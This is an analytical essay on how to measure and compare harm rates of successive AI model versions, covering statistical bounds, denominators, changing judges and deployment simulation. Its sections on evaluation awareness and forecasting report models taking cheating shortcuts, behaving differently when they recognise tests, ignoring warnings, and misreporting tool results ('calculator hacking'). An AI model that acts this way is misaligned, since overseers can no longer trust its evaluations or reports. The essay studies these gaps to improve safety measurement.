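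Because of this caution, a recipe that really fails 5% of the time is approved only 43% of the time with 59 runs, 90% confidence and a 10% tolerance. Choi and colleagues calculate that the developer would need to plan 128 runs to raise that chance to 80%.

Most of these recipes produced small classifiers, and failure meant missing an accuracy target rather than causing harm. The same calculation would work with a maximum harm rate as the target, but the developer would then have to measure the harm rate of the model from every run. Bounding one model's rate at 0.06% takes 5,000 harmless replies, so 59 models would require about 295,000. That total makes no allowance for wrong verdicts on individual models.

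### Whether commercial models share a recipe

Developers of commercial models change the data and training methods between releases, often in response to the last version's failures, so GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are not two samples from one fixed recipe. Cursor retrains Composer on new user reactions each time, and by Choi and colleagues' definition, new data alone makes a new recipe.

Their results support that strict definition. A recipe based on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers. The same training procedure failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues and in 5 of 29 on summaries. For a larger model, Mistral-7B, changing the training settings and instructions reduced the failure rate from 21% to 2%. A company that has made 59 good releases therefore cannot claim that its next release has less than a 5% chance of failing.

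The company can still rerun the recipe for the update it is planning. All 59 runs took about 7 minutes of computing for BERT-base and 2.6 hours for Qwen3-14B, a model with about 15 billion parameters. Nobody could afford to train one of the largest models from scratch 59 times, but many updates add a shorter round of training to an existing model, and a developer might be able to repeat only that round. The bound would then cover the random variation in that round, with all earlier training held fixed.

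A history of different recipes also has some value as a record of past practice. If the 59 releases had different chances of failure but were independent, their average chance of failure was probably below 5%, by the argument about varying chances in the previous section. The next release could still be much worse than that average. Independence is also doubtful, since new versions often start from the previous one and can inherit its faults.

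The objection also does not affect the finding that the results of repeated training vary by chance. Even if a company kept its recipe the same, one good version would not guarantee another. Choi and colleagues' repeated runs show how large this variation can be even with the same data and method.

Regulators already approve some versions before they exist. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize a plan for future changes together with a medical device, which lets the maker retrain the device's software without a new application as long as it follows the plan and meets the acceptance criteria. Choi and colleagues suggest adding an upper bound on the failure rate to those criteria. The bound would show in advance how often new versions are likely to fail their tests. Each version would still need to be tested, and the FDA's non-binding guidance already recommends that makers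 not install versions that fail. With a failure rate of *β*, a maker needs 1/(1 − *β*) training runs on average to get one acceptable version. For the recipe that failed in 12 of 59 runs, this is about 1.26.

### What to count in the denominator

Apart from the process failure rate, the formulas above count replies. A developer could instead count sessions, users or decisions, and the result can differ greatly. Suppose every session has 20 replies and 0.03% of all replies are harmful. Then 0.6% of sessions contain a harmful reply if no session has more than one, but only 0.03% do if harmful replies fill whole sessions. The reply rate alone doesn't show where the session rate falls between these two figures. An update can also change one rate without changing the other. If users of the new version get what they need in 10 replies instead of 20, the session rate can fall by half while the reply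 rate stays the same.

OpenAI's estimates of what users write show how the choice of population affects comparisons. About 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about the same share show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. As a share of messages, the figures are 0.05% for suicide and 0.03% for attachment. Part of this difference may arise because the message figure for suicide also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

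The debate about denominators is most developed in medicine. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, contrasts medicine with self-driving cars, where regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. Santoro considers three denominators for a hospital AI system: all the model's outputs, all decisions in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and all patient encounters in which the system is active.

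Suppose a hospital has 10,000 such encounters. In each one, the system produces 100 outputs and clinicians respond to three of them. If six patients come to harm in total, the harm rate is 0.0006% per output, 0.02% per decision and 0.06% per encounter. If an update then halves the number of outputs by removing only ones that clinicians never saw, the rate per output doubles even though the same number of patients are harmed.

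Decisions seem the best of the three for judging the system's effect on care, since counting them captures the times it could influence a clinician. Santoro notes, however, that most electronic health records do not mark them. Encounters are easier to estimate from existing data, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the diagnosis. He also points out that none of these rates would show whether the AI caused the harm, which requires a comparison with similar care without AI. A single overall rate can also hide higher rates for some groups of patients, so he wants hospitals to report rates separately by race, gender, insurance status and type of care.

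The FDA's public database of device problems has no usable denominator. The agency's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* warns readers not to use the reports to estimate rates, track them over time or compare devices, partly because many events go unreported and the database does not show how often people use a device.

*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by Tuoi Tre News, describes the TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons locate their instruments during sinus operations. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before the manufacturer added AI to the software in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. If the later reports cover about four years, the annual number of reports rose roughly ninefold.

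The rate per operation would be unchanged if surgeons also used the device nine times as often, but the article does not give the number of operations. More complete reporting could also explain part of the increase. The device's current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence links it to the injuries. The increase is a good reason to investigate the update, but it does not measure the update's effect.

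Dividing reports by the number of devices is easy but not very informative. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports to 823 AI devices, or a little over one report per device. But more than 98% of the reports concerned fewer than five devices, so the average describes almost none of them. They add that the manufacturers with the most reports may simply be the most diligent about filing them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of the AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had adverse events reported after going on sale, a lower share than for devices without AI. That comparison counts a device used in one clinic the same as a device used in a thousand hospitals.

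When nobody records how much a system is used, researchers look for a substitute. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for self-driving cars. For deepfakes, it estimates the number of tools in use from the stars that people give the main deepfake projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Miles driven approximate the opportunities for a crash, but a star shows only that someone was interested in a tool, and one person with that tool can make thousands of fake videos.

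A substitute can still show a broad trend. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compares an index of AI use with an index of incidents and finds that use is growing substantially faster, even when the method varies. Incidents per unit of use therefore seem to be falling. But the comparison rests on three annual figures, counts both near misses and actual harms, and measures mostly consumer use. It also pools many systems, so it cannot show whether a particular update made a system safer.

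## What must stay the same for two versions to be compared

To show that an update made a system safer, a developer has to compare the new version's harm rate with the old one's. If the users, the judge or the test conditions also changed between the two measurements, the difference between the rates reflects those changes as well as the update.

### Comparable targets and valid measurements

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make such a comparison sound. They discuss attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that testers can get a system to fulfil, but the conditions apply to any harm rate. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities the two rates are meant to estimate must be worth comparing. A medical trial that compared three-year survival on the old treatment with two-year survival on the new one would fail this condition, however many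 patients took part. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate must be a good estimate of its target quantity.

They define a target exactly with a probabilistic threat model, which consists of a criterion for which replies count as harmful, a distribution of goals (how often attackers want each harmful thing) and the conditions of the attack, such as the attackers' resources and information. The tester also has to choose how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single verdict. The formula *r*(*v*, *D*) includes the criterion and the distribution, but not the conditions or the rule for combining attempts.

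One of their experiments shows how much that rule matters. They gave 100 harmful requests to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models under 49 sampling settings, and drew 49 replies to each request under each setting. About 20% of single replies were harmful under nearly all the settings. But the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply in 49 rose with the temperature, the setting that controls how random the replies are. A higher temperature made many requests less likely to draw a harmful reply, but raised others from almost no chance to a small one. Even a 1% chance per reply gives a 39% chance of at least one harmful reply in 49.

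An update could change how often a persistent attacker succeeds without changing the rate of harmful replies. Suppose Version 1 always gives a harmful reply to 20 of 100 requests and never to the other 80, while Version 2 gives one to every request 20% of the time. Both have a rate of 20% per reply. An attacker with 49 attempts at each request would succeed on 20 requests with Version 1 and almost certainly on all 100 with Version 2. The developer should use the rate per reply to predict what happens to people who ask once, and the rate over many attempts to predict what a persistent attacker can do. Comparing one version's rate per reply with the other's rate over many attempts doesn't show how the versions differ on either measure.

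The test prompts also have to represent what the test is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that another research team had written to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. On a test like this, a model that refuses more prompts after an update will appear safer, even if it has only become less useful.

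The software that runs the model must stay the same. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested AI coding agents with a user who insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies when it ran in Gemini CLI, and in all six when it ran in OpenCode. Six replies from each program are too few to establish a difference, since chance alone would produce a gap this large about 18% of the time. Still, a developer who changes the model and the software together cannot tell which one changed the behaviour.

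Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) argue in *RADE* that we should compare whole deployed systems in a stated setting, instead of models. They include in the setting the requests, the available human oversight, and limits on delay, privacy and computing resources. They point out that a system close to its resource limit may respond to heavy load by shortening the text the model sees or switching off a check on its answers. The harm rate could then rise without any announced update, although in the strict sense of "version" the system would be a new one until the load fell.

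### When the traffic changes

As in the routing example, suppose that 1% of requests are risky and that Version 1 gives harmful replies to 2% of these and 0.01% of the ordinary ones, for a harm rate of 0.030%. This time Version 2 halves both rates, to 1% and 0.005%. But after its release, risky requests rise to 3% of the traffic, so its harm rate is

$$0.03\times 1\%+0.97\times 0.005\%\approx 0.035\%.$$

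The overall rate rose by about a sixth, although Version 2 is half as likely to give a harmful reply to either kind of request. The table also includes two rates that nobody observed but that the developer can calculate from the same figures.

| | Old mix (1% risky) | New mix (3% risky) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.030% | 0.070% |
| Version 2 | 0.015% | 0.035% |

A regulator who wants to know whether the service now does more harm per request should compare the rates that occurred, 0.030% and 0.035%. A developer who wants to know whether the update improved the handling of the requests the chatbot used to receive should compare 0.030% with 0.015%. Deciding whether to bring Version 1 back requires comparing the versions on current traffic, where the switch would double the rate of harm from 0.035% to 0.070%.

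We can split the overall rise into an effect of the update and an effect of the traffic, but the size of each depends on which we change first. If we change the version first, the update lowers the rate by 0.015 percentage points and the traffic then raises it by 0.020. If we change the mix of requests first, the traffic raises the rate by 0.040 points and the update then lowers it by 0.035. The total rise is 0.005 points either way. A developer who says that an update prevented a certain amount of harm therefore has to say which mix of requests they used to calculate it.

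In this example, Version 2 is safer whatever the mix of requests, because it is better at both kinds. Suppose instead that Version 2 halves the rate on risky requests but doubles the rate on ordinary ones, to 0.02%. It is then safer only if more than about 1% of requests are risky. With 3% risky requests, the overall rate is 0.070% for Version 1 and 0.049% for Version 2. With 0.5%, the rates are 0.020% and 0.025%. Two evaluators who used different mixes could therefore rank the versions in opposite orders without either making a mistake.

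Adjusting for the mix of requests works only if the categories mean the same thing in both periods. If the risky requests have become riskier, a single "risky" category hides the change. If Version 2 can browse the web and users start sending requests that need it, Version 1 has no rate for those requests. The update may also have caused the change in traffic. For example, if Version 2 refuses more often, some users will rephrase a risky request and send it again, which raises the share of risky requests. Holding the mix fixed would then remove part of the update's effect.

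In a December 2026 post on measuring whether its models behave as intended, OpenAI lists changing users, tasks and settings among the obstacles to comparing models on live use. It also says that monitors can miss bad behaviour, and that safeguards that block an action hide what the model would have done without them. So if a developer tightens a filter and updates the model in the same week, any change in the live harm rate combines the effects of both.

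### Testing both versions on the same inputs

Developers can rule out a change in traffic as the cause of a difference in harm rates by giving both versions the same inputs. Let *b* be the number of inputs that draw a harmful reply only from the new version, and *c* the number that draw one only from the old version. With *n* inputs, the new version's harm rate minus the old version's is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Inputs that draw harmful replies from both versions, or from neither, cancel out.

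If the update made no difference to the harm rate, a changed outcome should be a new failure about as often as a repaired one. The American psychologist Quinn McNemar published a test of this in 1947, based on the statistic

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

Without a real difference, and with enough changed outcomes, chance produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time.

Suppose the developer gives the same 100,000 prompts to both versions, and Version 1 produces 30 harmful replies and Version 2 produces 15. Twelve prompts draw harmful replies from both, so 18 do so only from Version 1 (*c*) and 3 only from Version 2 (*b*). The statistic is then 10.7. An exact calculation, which treats the 21 changed outcomes as coin tosses, gives a probability of about 0.15% for a split at least this uneven. If the developer had used a separate sample of 100,000 prompts for each version and found the same totals,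 that calculation on all 45 harmful replies would have given about 3.6%. The paired evidence is stronger entirely because of the 12 shared failures. When two versions fail on completely different prompts, pairing barely strengthens the evidence about the average.

Testing both versions on the same prompts shows which prompts changed from safe to harmful replies, or the reverse. Suppose both versions produce 30 harmful replies but share only five of the prompts. The harm rate is unchanged and McNemar's statistic is zero, yet 25 prompts that Version 1 handled safely now draw harmful replies. These new failures may be worse than the 25 that the update fixed. Abbas and colleagues contrast a badly rewritten meeting note, which the user can fix, with an unauthorized action on a customer's account. They would set a separate limit on the probability of each severe kind of failure instead of averaging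 them. A developer who follows this advice needs to count new failures by kind.

Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026), in *Alteron*, found a large change of this sort in a text classifier, a program that assigns labels to texts. Their tool makes small edits to the texts and checks whether the labels change as they should. Adding extra spaces, for example, should not change a label. After one update, accuracy on the original texts rose from 46% to 73%. But of the 7,513 texts that both versions had labelled correctly, the share that kept the correct label when extra spaces were added fell from 69% to 45%, or by about 1,800 texts. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have released the new version without noticing this drop.

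Hossain and colleagues made 81 such comparisons across three successive updates and found 16 deteriorations, 11 of them serious enough under their rules to block a release. Most followed the update that replaced the model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. Storing the model's numbers less precisely caused only one.

These classifiers were not producing harmful text, and the test has a limitation when used for safety work. The tool compares versions only on texts that both label correctly, so it leaves out any text that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. A developer who wants to count new harms should keep every pair of results. A poor classifier can also be steady, since one that gives every text the same label will never change its answer because of a space.

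Because language models' replies are partly random, two versions can appear to differ even when the update changed nothing. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts has a 5% chance of drawing a harmful reply from either version. Comparing one reply from each version will show, on average, about 48 apparent new failures and 48 apparent repairs. The developer can measure this random variation by running Version 1 twice on the same prompts. To find out whether a particular prompt has become more dangerous, the developer needs many replies to it from both versions.

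The same randomness distorts tests that developers build from old failures. Version 1 will give harmful replies to about 50 of those 1,000 prompts on the first run. If the developer makes a test from these 50, Version 1's original replies have a harm rate of 100%, while Version 2's rate will be about 5%. Version 1 would also score about 5% on a second run, so the apparent improvement comes from how the prompts were selected. Rerunning Version 1 corrects this error, but if some prompts are riskier than others, the test will still over-represent Version 1's weak points and may leave out those that the update created.

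According to its December post, OpenAI gives AI agents a large amount of computing power to search for bad behaviour in its models, and the agents adapt each attempt to the model's previous response. This search should find more failures than a fixed list of tests would, but the failure counts of two versions can't be compared because each version faces different tests. When the search exposes a gap in OpenAI's tests, the company checks the findings and turns them into fixed tests that it can run on every model.

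### When the judge changes

Identical replies can receive different scores if the tool that scores them has changed. In the early 2020s, many researchers used the Perspective API, a free online scoring service from Google's Jigsaw team, to measure how toxic a model's text was. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, 2023) explains that Jigsaw updated the scoring models without announcement, and that users could not choose or see which version they were using.

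Pozzobon and three co-authors took texts that earlier researchers had generated with several models and published, and had the service score them again. Every model's scores fell sharply. For GPT-3, the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of a toxic prompt had averaged 0.75, and it now averaged 0.62. Anyone comparing a new model's current score with GPT-3's published one would have credited the new model with an improvement of up to 0.13 that came from the change in the scorer.

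The rankings changed as well. HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time, had scored its models on different dates. When HELM had been running for only about six months, the team rescored all 37 models on one date, and text-curie-001 moved from 34th to 23rd, towards the less toxic end.

Pozzobon advises benchmark maintainers to keep a control set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. Because the texts never change, any change in their scores comes from the judge. If the scores have changed, maintainers should rescore every older model and mark or remove the results they cannot update. OpenAI similarly recomputed GPT-5's results after its graders changed.

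A control set can only reveal drift on the kinds of text it contains. An unchanged judge may still make more mistakes on a new version of a system because that version writes differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite researchers whose judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe reply as harmful. They therefore recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system it scores.

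With rare harms, small differences in accuracy can be larger than the effect of an update. In the first section's example, a judge that caught 90% of harmful replies but wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless ones turned a true rate of 0.03% into a measured 0.13%. If that is the result for Version 1, and the judge wrongly flags two in 1,000 of Version 2's harmless replies, Version 2 measures 0.23% with the same true rate. In principle, the developer can correct a measured rate *m* by solving the earlier equation for *r*:

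$$r=\frac{m-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This correction works only with error rates measured on the same version. A developer who applied Version 1's false-alarm rate to Version 2 would get a corrected rate of 0.14%, nearly five times the true rate. To distinguish a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 with any confidence, people would have to check more than 10,000 harmless replies from each version.

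Having people review only the replies the judge flags takes less work. Out of 100,000 replies from Version 2, the judge would flag about 227, and careful reviewers would keep the 27 that were really harmful. Doing the same for Version 1 would also leave 27, so the false difference would disappear. This review removes false alarms but doesn't find harmful replies the judge missed, so the comparison still assumes that the judge misses the same share of them in both versions.

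### When the model recognizes the test

A developer may keep the inputs and the judge fixed and still run a different test on each version, because newer models are better at noticing that they are in one. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters for a comparison when it changes behaviour. If *t*(*v*) is a version's harm rate on the test, *r*(*v*) its rate on comparable cases in real use, and *g*(*v*) = *t*(*v*) − *r*(*v*) the gap between them, then

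$$t(v_2)-t(v_1)=\big[r(v_2)-r(v_1)\big]+\big[g(v_2)-g(v_1)\big].$$

The test measures the update's effect correctly, even though both of its rates are wrong, if the gap between the measured and true rates is the same for both versions and so cancels out. If the gap changes, the developer cannot tell that change from a real improvement.

OpenAI's December post gives a reason to expect the gap between a model's behavior in tests and in real use to change from one generation to the next. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, artificial data and obstacles that look designed to test them, so an environment that seemed realistic to one generation may seem obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar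 results on most tests of whether the model behaves as intended. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground. That would follow if models behaved better when they recognized a test, but there is evidence that they can behave either better or worse in tests than in real use.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested two successive versions of Anthropic's model Fable on a task with a tempting shortcut that counts as cheating. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. With one line added to say that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rates were 53% and 7%. The newer version's advantage was therefore 23 percentage points without the line and 46 points with it. peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and chose the added line because it had seemed the most telling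 in an earlier experiment. On a different task, which was not designed as a trap but had flaws a model could exploit, Fable 5.2 did exploit them.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), published through OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the test measured whether models respect warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymized records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, they mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

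The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to explain this. According to Infobae, 61.3% of attempts succeeded when the model guessed the purpose correctly, compared with 22.8% when it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. These figures show only a correlation, but Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, in which telling the models the correct purpose raised their success substantially and telling them a wrong one lowered it. Telling them that they were being evaluated made no significant difference.

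*HarvestBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in a harvesting game in which an AI agent has to give something up to avoid killing animals. When the researchers told two of Anthropic's models that the game was an evaluation, Sonnet 5 killed 10% of the animals, down from 19%, while Haiku 4.5 showed no significant change. When they added that the treatment of animals would be scored, both models killed fewer than 1%.

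A new version can therefore improve its score just by correctly guessing the purpose of a test more often. Suppose a model always makes one of the two guesses Infobae describes, and succeeds at the rates reported for them. If Version 1 guesses correctly 40% of the time and Version 2 does so 80% of the time, the success rate rises from 38% to 54%. This could happen even if the two versions behave the same in real use, where models seldom think about tests.

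OpenAI says the warning test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it also tended to do better in real use. This is encouraging for a developer choosing between two versions, since the choice depends on their order and not on the exact rates. It is less helpful for showing that a version stays below a fixed limit. The order is also uncertain when scores are close. The gaps between test and real-use scores ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points, so two models with the same test score could differ by as much as 27 points in real use. The finding also rests on only six models, and Infobae reports that Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the match between test cases and real ones is approximate. It therefore supports using such tests to detect large differences between versions, but not small ones.

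Evaluators can measure the gap directly, as Hsu and Arnesen say they have begun to do. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) proposes a "Safety Validity Gap", the absolute difference in a safety score between two contexts that mean the same but differ in how much they look like a test. It also measures the gap on harmless prompts, where it should be close to zero, to check that the procedure works. Comparing versions also requires the sign of the gap. If testing overstates one version's harm by 10 points and understates another's by 10, both have the same absolute gap, but the measured difference between them is off by 20 points.

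Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor measure of how often it recognizes a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes such counts as a lower bound, because a model may recognize a test without writing so and outside researchers often see only part of its reasoning. An update that makes a model write less could lower the count without making the tests more convincing. Such reasoning is also not always about tests. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task itself, whether the model is in a test or in real use.

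Another approach is to make tests harder to recognize. Williams and colleagues had models continue real past conversations and found that the models judged these to be tests about as rarely as they did real traffic. OpenAI warns that the method is less reliable for agents that use tools, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses and an inconsistent response can reveal that the setting is artificial.

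## Predicting a new version's harm rate from old conversations

Before approving Version 2, a developer wants to know *r*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub>), its harm rate on the requests it will receive after release. Those requests have not arrived yet, but the developer can run Version 2 on requests that Version 1 received and use the resulting rate, *r*(*v*<sub>2</sub>, *D*<sub>1</sub>), as a forecast. The forecast will be good if the requests change slowly and the test reproduces the conditions of real use. OpenAI's researchers tried this on successive ChatGPT models and compared their forecasts with the rates after release.

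### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues call the method deployment simulation. It has five steps:

1. The developer draws a random sample of recent conversations with the current model and removes identifying details. In each one, the developer keeps everything up to a particular user message and discards the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer does not yet track.
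4. For each kind of misbehaviour, the developer fixes the instructions for an AI judge, runs the judge on the replies, and takes the share it flags as the forecast.
5. After the release, the developer runs the same judge on the new model's real replies and compares the two rates.

In the invented example, Version 2 would answer 100,000 requests that users once sent to Version 1. If the judge flagged 15 replies, the forecast harm rate would be 0.015%. The developer could collect all 100,000 replies before any user saw Version 2. For harms common enough to appear in such a sample, this weakens the sceptic's third premise, that updates arrive before measurement is complete.

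The comparison in the fifth step tests only how well the simulation predicts the judge's flags. If the judge misses half of the harmful replies both before and after the release, the forecast will look just as accurate as it would with a perfect judge. The judge's accuracy therefore needs a separate check.

### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. They tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate and extremism, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing a tool's results. They used GPT-5 as the judge, with instructions for each category.

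The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered forecasts and hypotheses in advance only for GPT-5.4, on 6 March 2026. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts. They state that nobody on the team looked at GPT-5.4's real rates until the next day, so the main forecasts were completed after the release but before the team knew the outcome.

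The first hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming nothing had changed since GPT-5.2. The second was that it would be more accurate than forecasts from OpenAI's existing test of difficult prompts, which the team converted into real-use rates by fitting a line to earlier models' results. The third was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of GPT-5.4's real replies.

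The team calculated the third threshold by assuming that at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour existed, and that their audit would find any kind that occurred at least ten times in the sample. To keep the total chance of a miss at 5%, they allowed a 0.5% chance of missing each kind. A kind that occurs 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, a rate of 0.0029%, has about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. The audit found nothing new, as the team had predicted.

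That result depends on whether the audit can recognize a failure that nobody has described. The evidence that it can is one retrospective case. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. An audit of simulated replies would have found this before GPT-5.1's release, but the failure was fairly common.

### How accurate the forecasts were

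Williams and colleagues measure accuracy by the multiplicative error, which is the larger of the two rates (forecast and real) divided by the smaller. If a forecast of 0.03% is off by a factor of 1.5, the real rate was either 0.02% or 0.045%. A count of zero could make the ratio infinite, so they add half a case to each count and one to each sample size.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. This figure pools the registered forecasts with the retrospective ones, but the median is also about 1.5 when calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4 alone. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

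| Category | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
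| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2, which nobody could have learned from GPT-5.2's record. But its forecast for calculator hacking was far off. Nine of the 20 forecasts were wrong by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low. For a developer with a maximum acceptable harm rate, these underestimates matter more than the median error, because they can lead to the release of a model that exceeds the limit.

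The first registered hypothesis failed. The team had chosen a score that penalizes a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed count. If the real rate is *q* and the forecast is *p*, and both are small, the penalty per reply exceeds that of a perfect forecast by about

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p}-q+p.$$

When two forecasts are wrong by the same ratio, the penalty is larger for the more common misbehaviour. The forecast for fabricated facts was 2.5 times too low and the one for extremism 3.5 times too low, but the penalty for fabricated facts was about 40 times as large. The simulation had a smaller penalty than assuming no change in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger.

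This average depends heavily on a few common categories. The simulation would have done better than the no-change assumption if fabricated facts were excluded, and worse by a wider margin if lying about tools were excluded. The team had also first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Correcting the error turned the simulation's small advantage into a small disadvantage. The study therefore gives no good reason to prefer either method overall.

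Simulating GPT-5.4 and reusing GPT-5.2's rates also give similar median errors, about a factor of 1.5, though the worst error is about a factor of 21 for the simulation and 5 for the old rates. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the simulation's forecasts and the real rates across three releases. But some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that separates common ones from rare ones will correlate well. On the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates.

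OpenAI argues that the categories whose rates change by a factor of at least 1.5 matter most, and the simulation did better than assuming no change in 8 of the 11 such categories for GPT-5.4. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where assuming no change is wrong by at least that factor. A developer does not know before a release which categories those will be.

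The simulation compares more favourably with OpenAI's test of difficult prompts, doing better in 6 of the 9 categories that the test covers (*p* = 0.047). The team does not count this as a confirmed result because they corrected an error in the rival forecasts after seeing the outcomes.

The simulation also predicted the direction of change correctly more often than the test of difficult prompts did. Among 13 cases in which a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the test in 7 (54%). Three of the test's six misses concerned extremism, where no version failed any prompt, so the test gave no direction.

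In a forum post, Williams and colleagues attribute the 92% to their GPT-5.4 study, but the paper's 13 cases come from three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and the test got two. If we include smaller changes, each method was right for 7 of GPT-5.4's 9 categories. The evidence that the simulation predicts the direction of large changes is encouraging, but most of it is retrospective.

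### Where the errors came from

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, as well as on GPT-5.2's. Let *F* be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, *S* the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and *R* the real rate. Then

$$\frac{F}{R}=\frac{F}{S}\times\frac{S}{R}.$$

The first ratio, *F*/*S*, shows the effect of using old conversations, since *F* and *S* share the same model and simulation. The second, *S*/*R*, shows how far the simulation departs from real use. The two errors can offset each other. If old conversations make a forecast too high by a factor of 1.5 and the simulation makes it too low by the same factor, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

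The largest errors came mainly from the second ratio. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that the simulation software produced replies differently from ChatGPT, a problem they say they have since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

This bears on the sceptic's second premise, that each update replaces the population. GPT-5.4's replies were all new, but the conversations leading up to them had changed so little that replaying GPT-5.2's conversations predicted GPT-5.4's harm rates to within a factor of 2.5 in all 20 categories. A developer can therefore predict a new version's harm rate by running that version on old conversations, as long as the conversations change slowly.

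The result also partly answers the objection that users adapt to a new model. The conversations behind *S* took place with GPT-5.4, so they already reflected changes in what users asked and in how they responded to the model's earlier replies. Neither change made a large difference over the roughly two to three months between the two samples.

A larger change in the product could cause a larger forecast error. In the previous section's example of a rise in risky requests, a simulation on the old requests would forecast a harm rate of 0.015%, while the real rate would be 0.035%, about 2.3 times as high. If Version 2 can send emails and Version 1 could not, the old conversations contain few requests that would test this ability. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence about such cases. They suggest using the most recent conversations, because harm rates also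 changed considerably within a single release.

Another limit is that the candidate writes only one reply, in a conversation that the old model helped to shape. Suppose Version 2 tends to give in after ten messages of pressure, while Version 1 refused so firmly that users gave up after two. Few saved conversations would then be long enough to reveal the problem. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several replies in a row, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

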